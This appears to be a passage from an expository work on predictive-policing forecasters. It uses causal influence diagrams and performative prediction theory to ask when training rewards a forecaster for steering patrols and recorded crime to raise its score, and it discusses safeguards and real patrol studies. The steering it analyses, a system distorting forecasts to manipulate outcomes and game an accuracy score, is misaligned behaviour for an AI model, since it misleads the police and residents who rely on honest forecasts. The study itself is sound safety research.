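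The simulations assume that control, one of the five conditions, is met. On score and horizon, they resemble the agent no more closely than the real PredPol did. Learnability is also missing, because the urn keeps only a count of incidents for each area and doesn't record how often the officer went there, so it can't distinguish more crime from more visits. An agent would need information about patrols to exploit their effect on the records. The repair adds this information and uses it to remove that effect from the training data.

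A vendor could still end up selecting for this drift if it chose among versions of the software by the total number of incidents discovered under each, because it would favour whichever version had sent officers where they could add the most records. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates a similar crime forecaster to study fairness over long periods, includes that total among its measures of the system's usefulness.

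## A retrained forecaster drawn as a causal influence diagram

In the Oakland and Baltimore simulations, patrols drifted towards certain areas, although no step selected forecasts for causing the drift. We can draw the program, the city and the score as a causal influence diagram to find out whether another way of training would select forecasts for that effect. Everitt and colleagues used such a diagram in 2019 to analyse the question-answering system that predicts a bankruptcy.

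A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for its score, and a chance node for anything else that matters. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision node means the system knows the value of the earlier node when it chooses. The arrows can't run in a circle, so a feedback loop that runs over several months needs a new set of nodes for each month.

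For a crime forecaster, the forecast is the decision and the score is the utility. Patrols, actual crime and recorded crime are chance nodes. Once a police department follows the program, four arrows connect these nodes, however the makers train it:

- forecast → patrols, because officers go where the map points
- patrols → actual crime, because patrols deter some offenders
- actual crime → recorded crime, because residents report some offences
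- patrols → recorded crime, because officers discover others

The training determines which arrows lead into the score.

### When a diagram permits an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to influence something because the influence raises the score. A decision-maker has such an incentive on *X* if, for every policy that achieves the best expected score, some alternative decision *d* gives

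E[*U*(*X*←*d*) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*]

Here *U* is the score and *c* is what the decision-maker knows. *U*(*X*←*d*) is the score if *X* took the value it would have under decision *d*, but the actual decision stayed the same.

Suppose a program flags one of two streets each night and a patrol goes there. The program scores a hit if the records then show a crime on the flagged street. Birch Street has an open drug market, so officers who go there often find an offence.

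| Street | Chance of a recorded crime without a patrol | Chance with a patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Ash Street | 30% | 35% |
| Birch Street | 20% | 50% |

The program's best choice is to flag Birch, which gives a hit rate of 50 per cent. If the flag stays on Birch but the patrol goes where a flag on Ash would have sent it, the hit rate falls to 20 per cent. Moving the patrol alone changes the score, so by the definition the program has an incentive to control patrols.

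Everitt and colleagues prove that you can check for such incentives without any numbers. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the score. Here "admits" means only that some set of numbers would create the incentive in a diagram of that shape. If patrols made no difference to the records on either street, there would be no incentive even though the path would still exist.

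So a missing path rules out the incentive if the diagram is right, but a path means only that the incentive is possible. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that predicting behaviour from incentives assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it, whereas a real learner may not discover an incentive that is present. Of the five conditions, a diagram can show control, a live score and the horizon, but not learnability or direction.

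The path has to start at the decision. The 2019 version of the analysis also counted changes that would raise an agent's score but that the agent can't bring about. Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately. Under the 2019 version, a forecaster scored on hits would also have an incentive for warm evenings if those brought more recorded crime.

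The criterion also excludes side effects. A forecast may change how much overtime officers work, but if overtime doesn't affect the score, the program has no incentive to control it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome, by their definition, only if the diagram contains the same kind of path, so the criterion fits their distinction between an aim and a side effect.

### One program, four ways of training it

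The four versions below start from the same nodes, and each adds something to the one before.

| Version | Arrow that it adds | What the program may have an incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | None | Only its match with old records |
| Monthly refit | Recorded crime → next month's training data | Only its match with old records |
| Live score | Recorded crime → score of the forecast that steered the patrols | Patrols, actual crime and recorded crime that month |
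| Yearly total | Recorded crime in every later month → the same score | Patrols, actual crime and recorded crime in all those months |

In the archive version, the makers train the program once, on records from before the police used it. The forecast affects the score directly, since a closer match to the records scores higher, but no path from the forecast to the score runs through patrols or crime. If neither street had regular patrols in those years, the program flags Ash (30 per cent against 20) and keeps flagging it.

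Monthly refitting makes this a retraining loop. January's forecast steers January's patrols, which change the records used to fit February's forecast. But the makers fit February's forecast to records that already exist, so its effect on patrols can't improve that fit.

A diagram covering both months would have a path from January's forecast to February's score. That path creates no incentive for January's forecast, because the makers chose that forecast by January's score alone. PredPol, HunchLab's forecaster and Chicago's heat list resemble this version, though their makers refitted them at different intervals.

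In the example, the program is refitted monthly and keeps flagging the street where patrols began. If they began on Ash, the figures in last month's records are 35 per cent for Ash and 20 per cent for Birch, so the program flags Ash again. If they began on Birch, the figures are 50 per cent for Birch and 30 per cent for Ash, so it flags Birch again. A program that starts on Ash therefore stays there, although Birch would give it more hits.

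With a live score, the makers would let officers follow each candidate forecast for a month and keep the one with the most hits. Each candidate would then benefit from the records that its own patrols produce, and Birch would win by 50 per cent to 35. One path to the score runs from the forecast through patrols to recorded crime. Another also passes through actual crime, because patrols can deter crime and so reduce the number of records.

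Testing on new records isn't enough to create this version if every candidate is tested on the same records and none of them affects the patrols, as in HunchLab's final test. If training moves a forecast towards new records but treats those records as fixed, the path may exist without the learner using it.

When the score is the yearly total, the decision is a policy, a rule that turns each month's records into the next forecast. The score adds up the hits from all twelve months. Everitt and colleagues note that their single-decision criterion covers the choice of a policy like this. Suppose that after a month of regular patrols, residents of Ash Street begin to trust the police and report more, which raises the street's figure from 35 to 60 per cent. Birch still scores higher in January, but over the year a policy that stays on Ash averages 58 per cent and one that stays on Birch averages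 50, because the yearly total also counts the effect of January's forecast on what residents report through December.

*MONA* (2025) proves the corresponding result for AI agents in general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over many steps, each action comes with control incentives over all later states and rewards. MONA is a training method that rewards an action only for its immediate result and an approval score given at that step, which limits the incentive to the current step. A forecaster scored over a similarly short period would have no reason to win over the residents of Ash Street, but it could still gain from tonight's discoveries on Birch.

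### Changing whose decision it is

If the diagram treats each month's forecast as the decision, the monthly refit has no incentive to move patrols. Suppose instead that the vendor compares two training procedures, one that uses the past 30 days of records and one that uses the past 365. It runs each in a different district for a year and keeps the one with more hits. The decision is now the training procedure, which affects every forecast that year and, through the forecasts, the patrols, the records and the annual hit rate. The vendor's selection, which is the outer loop, therefore has an incentive to move patrols that none of the monthly refits has.

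If the decision is a police department's choice of software, the score is whatever the department wants from it, perhaps a fall in recorded burglary. The whole reason for buying the program is then to reduce actual crime by changing patrols. But the same diagram also permits an incentive to choose software that lowers recorded burglary without lowering actual burglary, for instance by sending officers to places where residents will report less.

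Splitting one system into two decisions can also hide an incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If an analyst draws only the critic as a decision-maker, with accuracy as its score, the diagram has no path through the reward. Yet the two parts together choose actions for the reward they bring. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with raising this problem. They draw the actor and the critic either as two decision-makers, which takes the case outside the single-decision criterion, or as one system, which makes the path appear.

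A police department could build such a pair by accident. One program, the forecaster, would predict how many incidents officers would record under each possible patrol plan, and another, the allocator, would adopt the plan with the highest number. The forecaster would only have to be accurate, but together the two programs would send officers where they would record the most incidents. HunchLab's forecaster predicted crime for places and times and didn't compare patrol plans, so its two parts didn't work this way.

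### Would the program change if its effects changed?

Kenton and colleagues also offer a test that starts from experiments instead of an assumed diagram. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, since it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat wouldn't adapt either if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

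Once trained, a patrol planner may keep doing the same thing even if the effects of its patrols change. But the same training in a different city would have produced a different planner, so the test applies to the training and the planner together.

The experiment is to change the rule by which one thing affects another, let the system relearn, and see whether its behaviour changes. A change in behaviour alone isn't enough, because the system must also be adapting for the sake of something its decision affects. To check this, Kenton and colleagues cut the decision off from everything it affects and see whether the system still responds to the changed rule.

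The urn model of Oakland fails this check. If the officer followed a fixed roster instead of the drawn ball, the officer's discoveries would still change the mix of balls, and therefore the draws, even though the draws would no longer affect anything.

The monthly refit is harder to judge, because it does respond when the effect of its forecasts changes. Suppose a new commander sends the patrol each night to whichever street the program did not flag, and the program fits only last month's records. When the program flags Ash, the patrol on Birch makes Birch look worse (50 per cent against 30), so the program flags Birch next month. The patrol then goes to Ash, Ash looks worse (35 against 20), and the program switches back.

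The program alternates like this forever, with an average hit rate of 25 per cent. Its behaviour changed, but not in order to get more hits. With a live score, it would move from Birch to Ash and stay there, because under the commander's new rule Ash gives it a hit rate of 30 per cent and Birch only 20.

By this definition, even the monthly refit is an agent in a modest sense when it comes to fitting old records, because training would choose different parameters if the makers scored the fit by a different formula. But the thought experiment requires a system that selects forecasts for their effect on patrols, and the refit doesn't do that.

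### Scoring only the forecasts that patrols never saw

The makers can also keep the live score and cut the arrow from forecasts to patrols. Armstrong and O'Rourke's safeguard for Oracles does this by scoring the program only on randomly chosen nights when nobody sees the forecast and officers follow their usual roster. If that roster includes neither street, the program scores best by flagging Ash, since Ash's 30 per cent is more than Birch's 20 and the drug market on Birch no longer adds hits.

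The remedy produces data slowly. If the department withholds one forecast in ten, the makers get about 36 scored nights a year. A conventional test needs about 290 nights to distinguish a rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent, which would take nearly eight years. A real program would need less time because it forecasts many blocks each night, though most of those blocks have far less crime. The department also loses any benefit the forecasts would bring on the withheld nights.

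Lasting effects are a more serious limit. If patrols have encouraged Ash Street residents to report more, they will also report more on nights when the forecast is withheld. A policy that flagged Ash on ordinary nights would then score better on the withheld ones. The path runs from earlier forecasts through patrols and reporting to the later score, so withholding works best when a patrol's effects fade before the next scored night. The 2019 analysis of this safeguard covered only a single question to an Oracle, where this problem doesn't arise.

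The roster also affects the score. If officers patrol Birch every night out of habit, their discoveries will still count toward the score when the forecast is withheld, but the program can't improve its score by causing them.

### Removing the credit for some effects

Withholding forecasts removes the credit for everything that forecast-led patrols do, including deterrence. A path-specific objective can remove the credit for one effect and keep it for another. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for situations with a "delicate" part, such as a user's political views, that is hard to set a goal for and easy to harm by steering it deliberately. Training still rewards an action for its effects on the score, except those that pass through the delicate part. The calculation excludes these by giving the delicate part the value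 it would have had under some default behaviour.

In the invented district from the first section, doubling the patrols cut offences from 100 to 95 a month but raised recorded crime from 45 to 48. A planner rewarded for recorded crime would therefore gain 3 by doubling them. The planner's makers could cut the arrow from patrols to recorded crime by counting discoveries as if the number of patrols had stayed the same. Residents would report 38 offences and officers would find about 5, for a total of about 43. Doubling the patrols would then lower the planner's reward by about 2, because only deterrence would affect the count. A planner rewarded for less recorded crime would lose 3 by doubling the patrols under the original count, because officers find more offences, but would gain about 2 under the new one.

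Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the short path if one of its own random movements has already knocked the person in. It still responds to the delicate part of its world, the person's position, but doesn't set out to change it.

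The makers need to estimate what would have happened by default. They can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how things normally change, or hold the delicate part fixed as it is now. Farquhar and colleagues show that beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect the makers want, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions. If a department doubles its patrols for a year and crime falls, it can't also observe what the old patrols would have recorded after the same fall. It could approximate that record by separating the incidents residents report from those patrols discover, but only if patrols don't affect how readily residents report.

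Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, so that changing the user's opinions would not raise the score. They warned that the model must not include the effects of earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues point out that such models are commonly trained on past clicks and so do include those effects, which can bring back the incentive to change the user's opinions.

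A crime model has the same weakness. If it learned from months when patrols followed the flags, it predicts 50 per cent for Birch and 35 per cent for Ash. A planner scored on those predictions would pick Birch, although no arrow runs from its own patrols to its score. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the rules behind the chance and utility nodes don't depend on other rules in the diagram. Here the scoring rule depends on how past patrols affected the records.

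Even a perfect path-specific objective only removes an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. It slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The monthly refit can likewise stay on Birch for years without any incentive to do so. Fitting the program only to records from withheld nights would help with this, because forecast-led patrols add no discoveries on those nights.

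### Does the analyst decide the answer?

One objection is that the diagram's conclusions depend on what the analyst chooses to include. If the analyst leaves out patrols, recorded crime looks like the weather, something the program predicts but can't affect. Merging actual and recorded crime into one node hides the difference between causing a burglary and recording one. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to divide the world into nodes in real settings.

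Kenton and colleagues accept a version of the objection. In their method, whether something counts as a decision, a score or a chance event depends on what else the analyst includes in the diagram. If the real score is missing, the method treats its nearest causes as the score. An analyst who left out the hit rate could conclude that the program is pursuing recorded crime for its own sake.

Ward and colleagues add another choice, which is whether the diagram represents the actual world or an agent's own model of it. PredPol's model contained no patrols, so a diagram of that model has no arrow from forecasts to patrols, but a diagram of Los Angeles during the trials does. We need the diagram of the city to see what a training procedure could reward, while the program's own model helps show what it could plan.

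Each arrow is a testable claim, which weakens the objection. A department could hide the map from its sergeants in randomly chosen weeks and see whether patrols go to different places. In Plainfield, where patrols hardly ever entered the boxes, the arrow from forecasts to patrols was probably missing. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that an analyst knows how to measure and change. Actual crime doesn't fully meet that standard, so the arrows into and out of it rest partly on surveys and assumptions.

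The analyst still has to specify whose decision and which score the diagram describes, and different choices can give different answers about the same software. Once those are specified, the difference between a monthly refit and a live score is factual. It depends on whether the makers let each forecast direct patrols and then chose between forecasts by the results. The vendor's training code and test records would show whether they did.

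## A forecaster that changes the crime it predicts: stable and optimal forecasts

In the Ash and Birch example, the program could only choose which of two streets to flag. Most crime forecasters produce a probability or an expected count, and their makers can score them by how close it comes to the records. A causal influence diagram can show that such a score might reward a forecast for changing the records, but not whether the best-scoring forecast would raise or lower recorded crime. The direction depends on the numbers, and the theory of performative prediction provides a way to calculate it.

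Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Their main example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. They also mention crime forecasts, which send police to places where they may then deter crime. Economists had noticed the problem by 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued in a thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

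### Two ways for a forecast to be best

Let D(*f*) stand for the data that result when people use forecast *f*, and let ℓ(*Z*; *f*) be the loss, or penalty, that *f* receives on a record *Z*. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of *f* as its average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(*f*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *f*)], where *Z* comes from D(*f*)

The forecast appears twice in this formula, as the thing being scored and as a cause of the data. A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest performative risk (PR), which is a live score in terms of the five conditions.

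A forecast *f*ₛ is performatively stable if it satisfies a different equation:

*f*ₛ = the *f* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *f*)], where *Z* comes from D(*f*ₛ)

A stable forecast fits the records produced by its own use better than any other forecast would fit those same records. This comparison leaves out the records that the other forecasts would have produced if they had been used.

*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) uses predictive policing as its first example and compares stable and optimal forecasts to two solutions from game theory. A stable forecast is like a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does its best given what the other is doing. An optimal forecast is like a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and allows for the other's response.

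### One cell on the map

Suppose a program forecasts the chance *f* that the records will show a crime in one cell tonight. The higher the forecast, the more patrols go there, so the chance of a recorded crime becomes

*p* = *a* + *b*·*f*

where *a* is the chance if the forecast is zero, and *b* is how much the chance changes as the forecast goes from zero to certainty. If patrols add more records than they prevent, *b* is positive. If they prevent more than they add, it is negative.

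The score is squared error. The program loses (1 − *f*)² if the records show a crime and *f*² if they don't, so its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *a* + (*b* − 2*a*)*f* + (1 − 2*b*)*f*²

Suppose *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5. When the makers first fit the program to records from before anyone used it, it forecasts 0.3. Patrols respond, and the chance of a recorded crime rises to 0.45. The makers refit, the program forecasts 0.45, and the chance rises to 0.525. Each round closes half of the remaining gap to 0.6, where the forecast matches the records and refitting changes nothing. The stable forecast is therefore 0.6, or *a*/(1 − *b*), and its expected loss is 0.24.

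A forecast of 1 would score better than the stable forecast. It brings the most patrols, which raise the chance of a recorded crime to 0.8, and its expected loss is only 0.20. But it overstates that chance by 20 percentage points, while the stable forecast is exactly right on average. This is a small version of the thought experiment, because the forecaster scores best by predicting that crime is certain, which brings the patrols that make the prediction nearly true.

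With other values of *a* and *b*, the result can be quite different:

| *a* | *b* | Stable forecast | Loss of stable forecast | Best forecast | Loss of best forecast | Recorded crime under best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.275 | 0.149 | 0.1625 |

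In the second row, patrols affect the records as strongly as in the first, but the cell has less crime. The best forecast is now zero, which keeps officers away and halves recorded crime compared with the stable forecast. In the third row, the stable forecast is the worst possible forecast. In the last row, patrols deter crime, and the best forecast overstates the risk so that more patrols are sent.

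### An accuracy score favours predictable places

The expected loss can also be written as

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *f*)²

The first term is the loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows *p* exactly, because the cell is unpredictable. It is largest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when crime is certain or impossible. The second term is the forecast's error. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the second term, but one that influences *p* can also reduce the first, and may lower its total loss by accepting some error. In the first row of the table, the stable forecast loses 0.24 to unpredictability and nothing to error, while the forecast of 1 loses 0.16 to unpredictability and 0.04 to error, a total of 0.20.

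So a forecast can improve its score by moving recorded crime away from 50 per cent. In this one-cell model, if recorded crime under the stable forecast is below 50 per cent, the best-scoring forecast lowers it further, whether *b* is positive or negative. The sign of *b* only determines the method. If patrols add records, the forecast understates the risk, which keeps officers away, and if patrols prevent crimes, it overstates the risk, which brings officers in.

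Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example shows the same effect in two places at once. In a policing version with invented numbers, the program forecasts a chance of 50 per cent plus θ percentage points for a busy street and 50 per cent minus θ points for a quiet one. The true chances are 50 per cent plus or minus (10 + 0.2θ) points. The stable forecasts are 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. The optimal forecasts, 66.7 and 33.3 per cent, exaggerate the difference between the streets and also widen the true difference slightly, to 63.3 against 36.7 per cent.

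Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by stating the true probability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when their predictions influence it. In simulations, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found that the highest-scoring prediction was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 per cent. The paper also proves that if a forecast's influence is limited, special scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring prediction arbitrarily close to a stable one, but only for questions with two possible answers.

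Serious crime on any one block is rare, so the unpredictable part of the loss almost equals the crime rate (0.0099 if *p* is 0.01). Minimising the error is therefore close to minimising recorded crime, so the direction condition fails, as it did for squared error in the first section.

Changing the size of the cells can reverse this incentive. Suppose each of 100 blocks independently has a 1 per cent chance of a recorded crime tonight. If the program forecasts whether there will be a recorded crime anywhere in the 100 blocks, the chance is 63 per cent, and squared error would favour pushing it higher. Makers who redrew the map for convenience could reverse the incentive without noticing.

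### Why retraining stops at the stable forecast

Perdomo and colleagues call ordinary retraining repeated risk minimisation. Each new forecast *f*ₜ₊₁ is the one with the lowest average loss on the data from D(*f*ₜ), the data that the previous forecast produced. They prove that the process converges to a single stable forecast if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the forecast, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the forecast or the data change. For squared error in one cell, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of *b*. Retraining therefore converges if *b* is between −1 and 1, and each round multiplies the gap between the current and stable forecasts by *b*. If *b* is negative, the forecast overshoots each time, as in the last row of the table, where it goes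 from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.225 and converges to 0.2.

Real records are noisy. If the makers refit the forecast for the first cell every 30 nights, the recorded share of nights with a crime will typically differ from the true chance by about nine percentage points, so the forecast will fluctuate around 0.6 instead of settling there. Perdomo and colleagues prove that with enough data, retraining keeps the forecast close to the stable one.

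If the response is too strong or too abrupt, retraining may never settle. One of their examples translates easily to policing. Patrols visit a cell only when the forecast is at least 0.5, and the cell has a crime every night unless it is patrolled. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. No stable forecast exists, and the optimal forecast is 0.5. Peet-Pare and colleagues repeated Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants who adjust their details to suit a lender's model. Retraining converged when the applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded very strongly.

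Hotspot software has this kind of cut-off, because a cell is either on the list of top-ranked cells or not. The 2021 theorem does not cover such jumps. Perdomo's 2025 paper covers them by letting the forecaster choose at random between nearby forecasts. He proves that some learning algorithms can then efficiently find calibrated forecasts, which match the outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond to the forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes scored by squared error, a forecast that is calibrated in a suitably strong sense is also stable.

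When retraining does converge, it stops at the stable forecast because it ignores part of the slope of the loss. In the one-cell example, the full slope is

2(*f* − *p*) + *b*(1 − 2*f*)

The first part measures the mismatch between the forecast and the records, and the second measures how changing the forecast changes the records. Refitting treats the records as given, so it uses only the first part and stops when that part reaches zero. At 0.6 in the first cell, the second part is still −0.1, so a higher forecast would lower the loss. The kind of agent in the thought experiment would act on this second part.

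Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes retraining as a natural equilibrium dynamic, a process that tends to settle where the model and the data match. The resulting forecast is not necessarily a good one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove that the only stable forecast can be the one with the highest performative risk, as in the third row of the table.

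They also identify the point at which this becomes possible. If ε is at most γ/(2β), and the data respond smoothly in a certain sense, the performative risk is guaranteed to be bowl-shaped, with the best forecast at the bottom. In the one-cell example, the limit on ε is met when *b* is at most 0.5. When *b* is between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges, but the loss curve is a hump. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, retraining converges to the top of the hump, which is the forecast with the highest loss.

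Perdomo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between stable and optimal forecasts. In the one-cell example the bound is the size of *b*, so a *b* of 0.6 allows a gap of up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Miller and colleagues point out that the bound is often too loose to rule anything out.

In a starker example from Perdomo, the true chance is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 lower when the forecast is above 0.5. A forecaster that mixes 0.5 with a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has a loss of about 0.25, the worst possible here. Predicting 0 every time gives a loss of 0.01. He concludes that a forecaster must "steer" the data to perform well, and that calibration alone leads only to stability. Steering makes sense if the goal is accuracy, but it is also the behaviour treated as dangerous in the AI-risk argument.

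### What it would take to find the optimum

To find the optimal forecast, a program needs an estimate of how its forecasts change the records, which it can't get from the stable forecast alone. If the first cell has a forecast of 0.6 every night and a recorded crime on 60 per cent of nights, the records fit *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5. They fit *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0 equally well, and in that case patrols don't affect the records, so moving patrols wouldn't improve the program's accuracy.

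The program therefore needs records from nights with different forecasts, each labeled with the forecast used. Retraining produces some of these records by accident. In the first cell, raising the forecast from 0.3 to 0.45 raised recorded crime from 0.45 to 0.525, which gives a *b* of 0.5 if nothing else changed. But an ordinary refit doesn't use the old forecasts, so it can't calculate *b*.

Miller and colleagues describe two ways to look for the optimal forecast. One is to try different forecasts and move towards those with lower losses, without modelling how forecasts change the data. The other is to estimate that effect first, then use the estimate to calculate the best forecast. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists the same approaches, along with bandit methods, the kind of learning that Azavea proposed for Advisor.

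Both approaches require live experiments, and the first usually requires more data. Suppose the makers try forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 in the first cell, which produce recorded crime on 60 and 65 per cent of nights. A conventional test would need about 1,500 nights with each forecast to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The expected loss falls only from 0.24 to 0.23, and detecting that drop directly would take about 3,600 nights with each forecast. Pooling many similar cells would shorten the experiment, but real cells have far less crime, so they need far more observations.

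A simple search can also miss the best forecast when the loss curve is a hump. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.6, the best forecast is 0, with a loss of 0.15. But a search that starts at 0.9 and takes small steps towards a lower loss will go to 1, where the loss is 0.25 and a crime is recorded on 75 per cent of nights. So a learner can inflate recorded crime even when the best-scoring forecast would reduce it.

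All of this assumes that a given forecast always has the same effect. But the optimal forecast in the first cell claims certainty and is wrong one night in five, so officers might stop following the program. If sergeants lost faith in the map, *b* would shrink, and the program would lose the advantage it had gained by exaggerating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention research that allows for this kind of lost trust.

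### Do patrols raise or lower recorded crime?

The values of *b* so far are invented. Two studies of real patrols give evidence on its sign, but neither measures *b*, because police were either told to patrol a cell or told nothing.

Jabri studied PredPol in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. Until 20 November 2019, the day-shift maps used assaults, car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies and calls about gunshots. The department then added residential and commercial burglary, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar high-risk boxes they weren't told to patrol, adjusting for recent crime and for lasting differences between boxes.

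For every 1,000 boxes sent to officers for a shift, there were 2.9 to 3.1 fewer serious property and violent crimes, compared with an average of 9.3. When Jabri included the eight boxes around each one, the estimated drop was 4.8, so there was no sign that offenders had moved to neighboring boxes. Using a second method, Jabri also found a drop when comparing boxes just above and just below the program's cut-off. This evidence is weaker because Jabri had to reconstruct the program's risk scores with a neural network.

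Calls about gunshots, however, rose by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000 boxes, from an average of about 0.49. These calls can come from officers who hear shots, or from residents who are more willing to report them when police are nearby. Traffic incidents rose by 0.78 per 1,000, but this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. So *b* appears to be negative for serious crime and positive for gunshot calls and perhaps traffic incidents. Jabri likewise concludes that the direction of feedback loops depends on which crimes the program learns from.

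The effects on arrests differed by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell significantly, while arrests of Black people for those crimes did not clearly change. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents may have risen. This department didn't use traffic incidents to make its maps, so those records could not feed back into the forecasts.

The study's main weakness is that the department had no data on where its patrols went. Jabri treats the rise in gunshot calls as a sign that officers followed the map, but this evidence is indirect. The drop in serious crime is also only about twice its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), despite more than 2.3 million observations. A forecaster learning the same effect from one city's records would face the same difficulty.

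The Pittsburgh experiment in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* has better data on patrols and a stronger design. For 12 months from November 2017, the researchers predicted hot spots of serious violent crime every week. They split each of the city's six police zones in half, randomly chose which half would get extra patrols first, then alternated the halves weekly. Each week they gave police 36 hot spots in the halves due for extra patrols and withheld the hot spots in the other halves for comparison.

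Half of the hot spots were chronic, chosen by average crime over the past year. The other half were temporary, chosen by a neural network that predicted where crime was about to rise above its usual level. Hot spots on the police list received an average of 12.9 patrols a week, compared with 1.9 for those that police didn't know about.

| Type of hot spot | Serious violent crimes without extra patrols | Serious violent crimes with extra patrols | Change |
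|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | −23.8% |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | −33.3% |
| All | 95 | 71 | −25.3% |

These totals follow from the differences and percentages the paper reports. If patrols had no effect, a difference as large as 95 against 71 would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The paper's stronger statistical result comes from comparing hot spots by the number of patrols they received, which the researchers didn't randomise. However, they found almost no correlation between how violent a hot spot was and how often officers chose to patrol it. Foot patrols had a significant effect on crime, but car patrols did not. Crime in neighbouring cells may also have fallen slightly.

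The officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each. Two were for minor drug offences that the officers witnessed, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Department policy required officers to engage with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. Under different orders, officers could have made many more arrests in the same hot spots, so *b* depends on what a department tells its officers to do as well as on where it sends them.

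### Separating deterrence from discovery

A single value of *b* combines two effects. Suppose that raising the forecast from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of an offence by *d* and raises the chance that officers discover one by *s*, and that residents report a share *r* of offences. Ignoring offences that enter the records both ways,

*b* = *s* − *r*·*d*

Residents report many robberies, and the Pittsburgh patrols discovered very little, so deterrence outweighs discovery and *b* is negative. Hardly anyone reports drivers who run red lights, so *r* is close to zero and *b* is positive even if patrols make people drive more carefully.

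The two effects can also cancel out. If *r* is 0.5, *d* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1, then *b* is zero. Patrols prevent offences, but the number of recorded offences stays the same, because officers discover one extra offence for each prevented offence that residents would have reported. The stable and optimal forecasts are then identical, and the program can't improve its forecasts by moving patrols, even though moving them could still prevent crime.

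If *b* isn't zero, a program that really did minimise squared error over rare offences would overstate the risk of robbery, to bring in officers who deter it, and understate the risk of traffic offences, to keep away officers who would record them. Recorded offences of both kinds would fall. Actual robberies would fall too, but actual traffic offences would not, and they might rise.

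## A 2020 experiment in which a change of training method exposed a hidden incentive

Under ordinary refitting, the program never learns to act on any incentive to move patrols, so the incentive stays hidden. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably standard training methods keep such incentives hidden. They built two tiny problems in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and a larger simulation of a news site. Whether the learners exploited their effect on later results depended on the training method, even when they were scored the same way.

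### Two tests of caring only about the present

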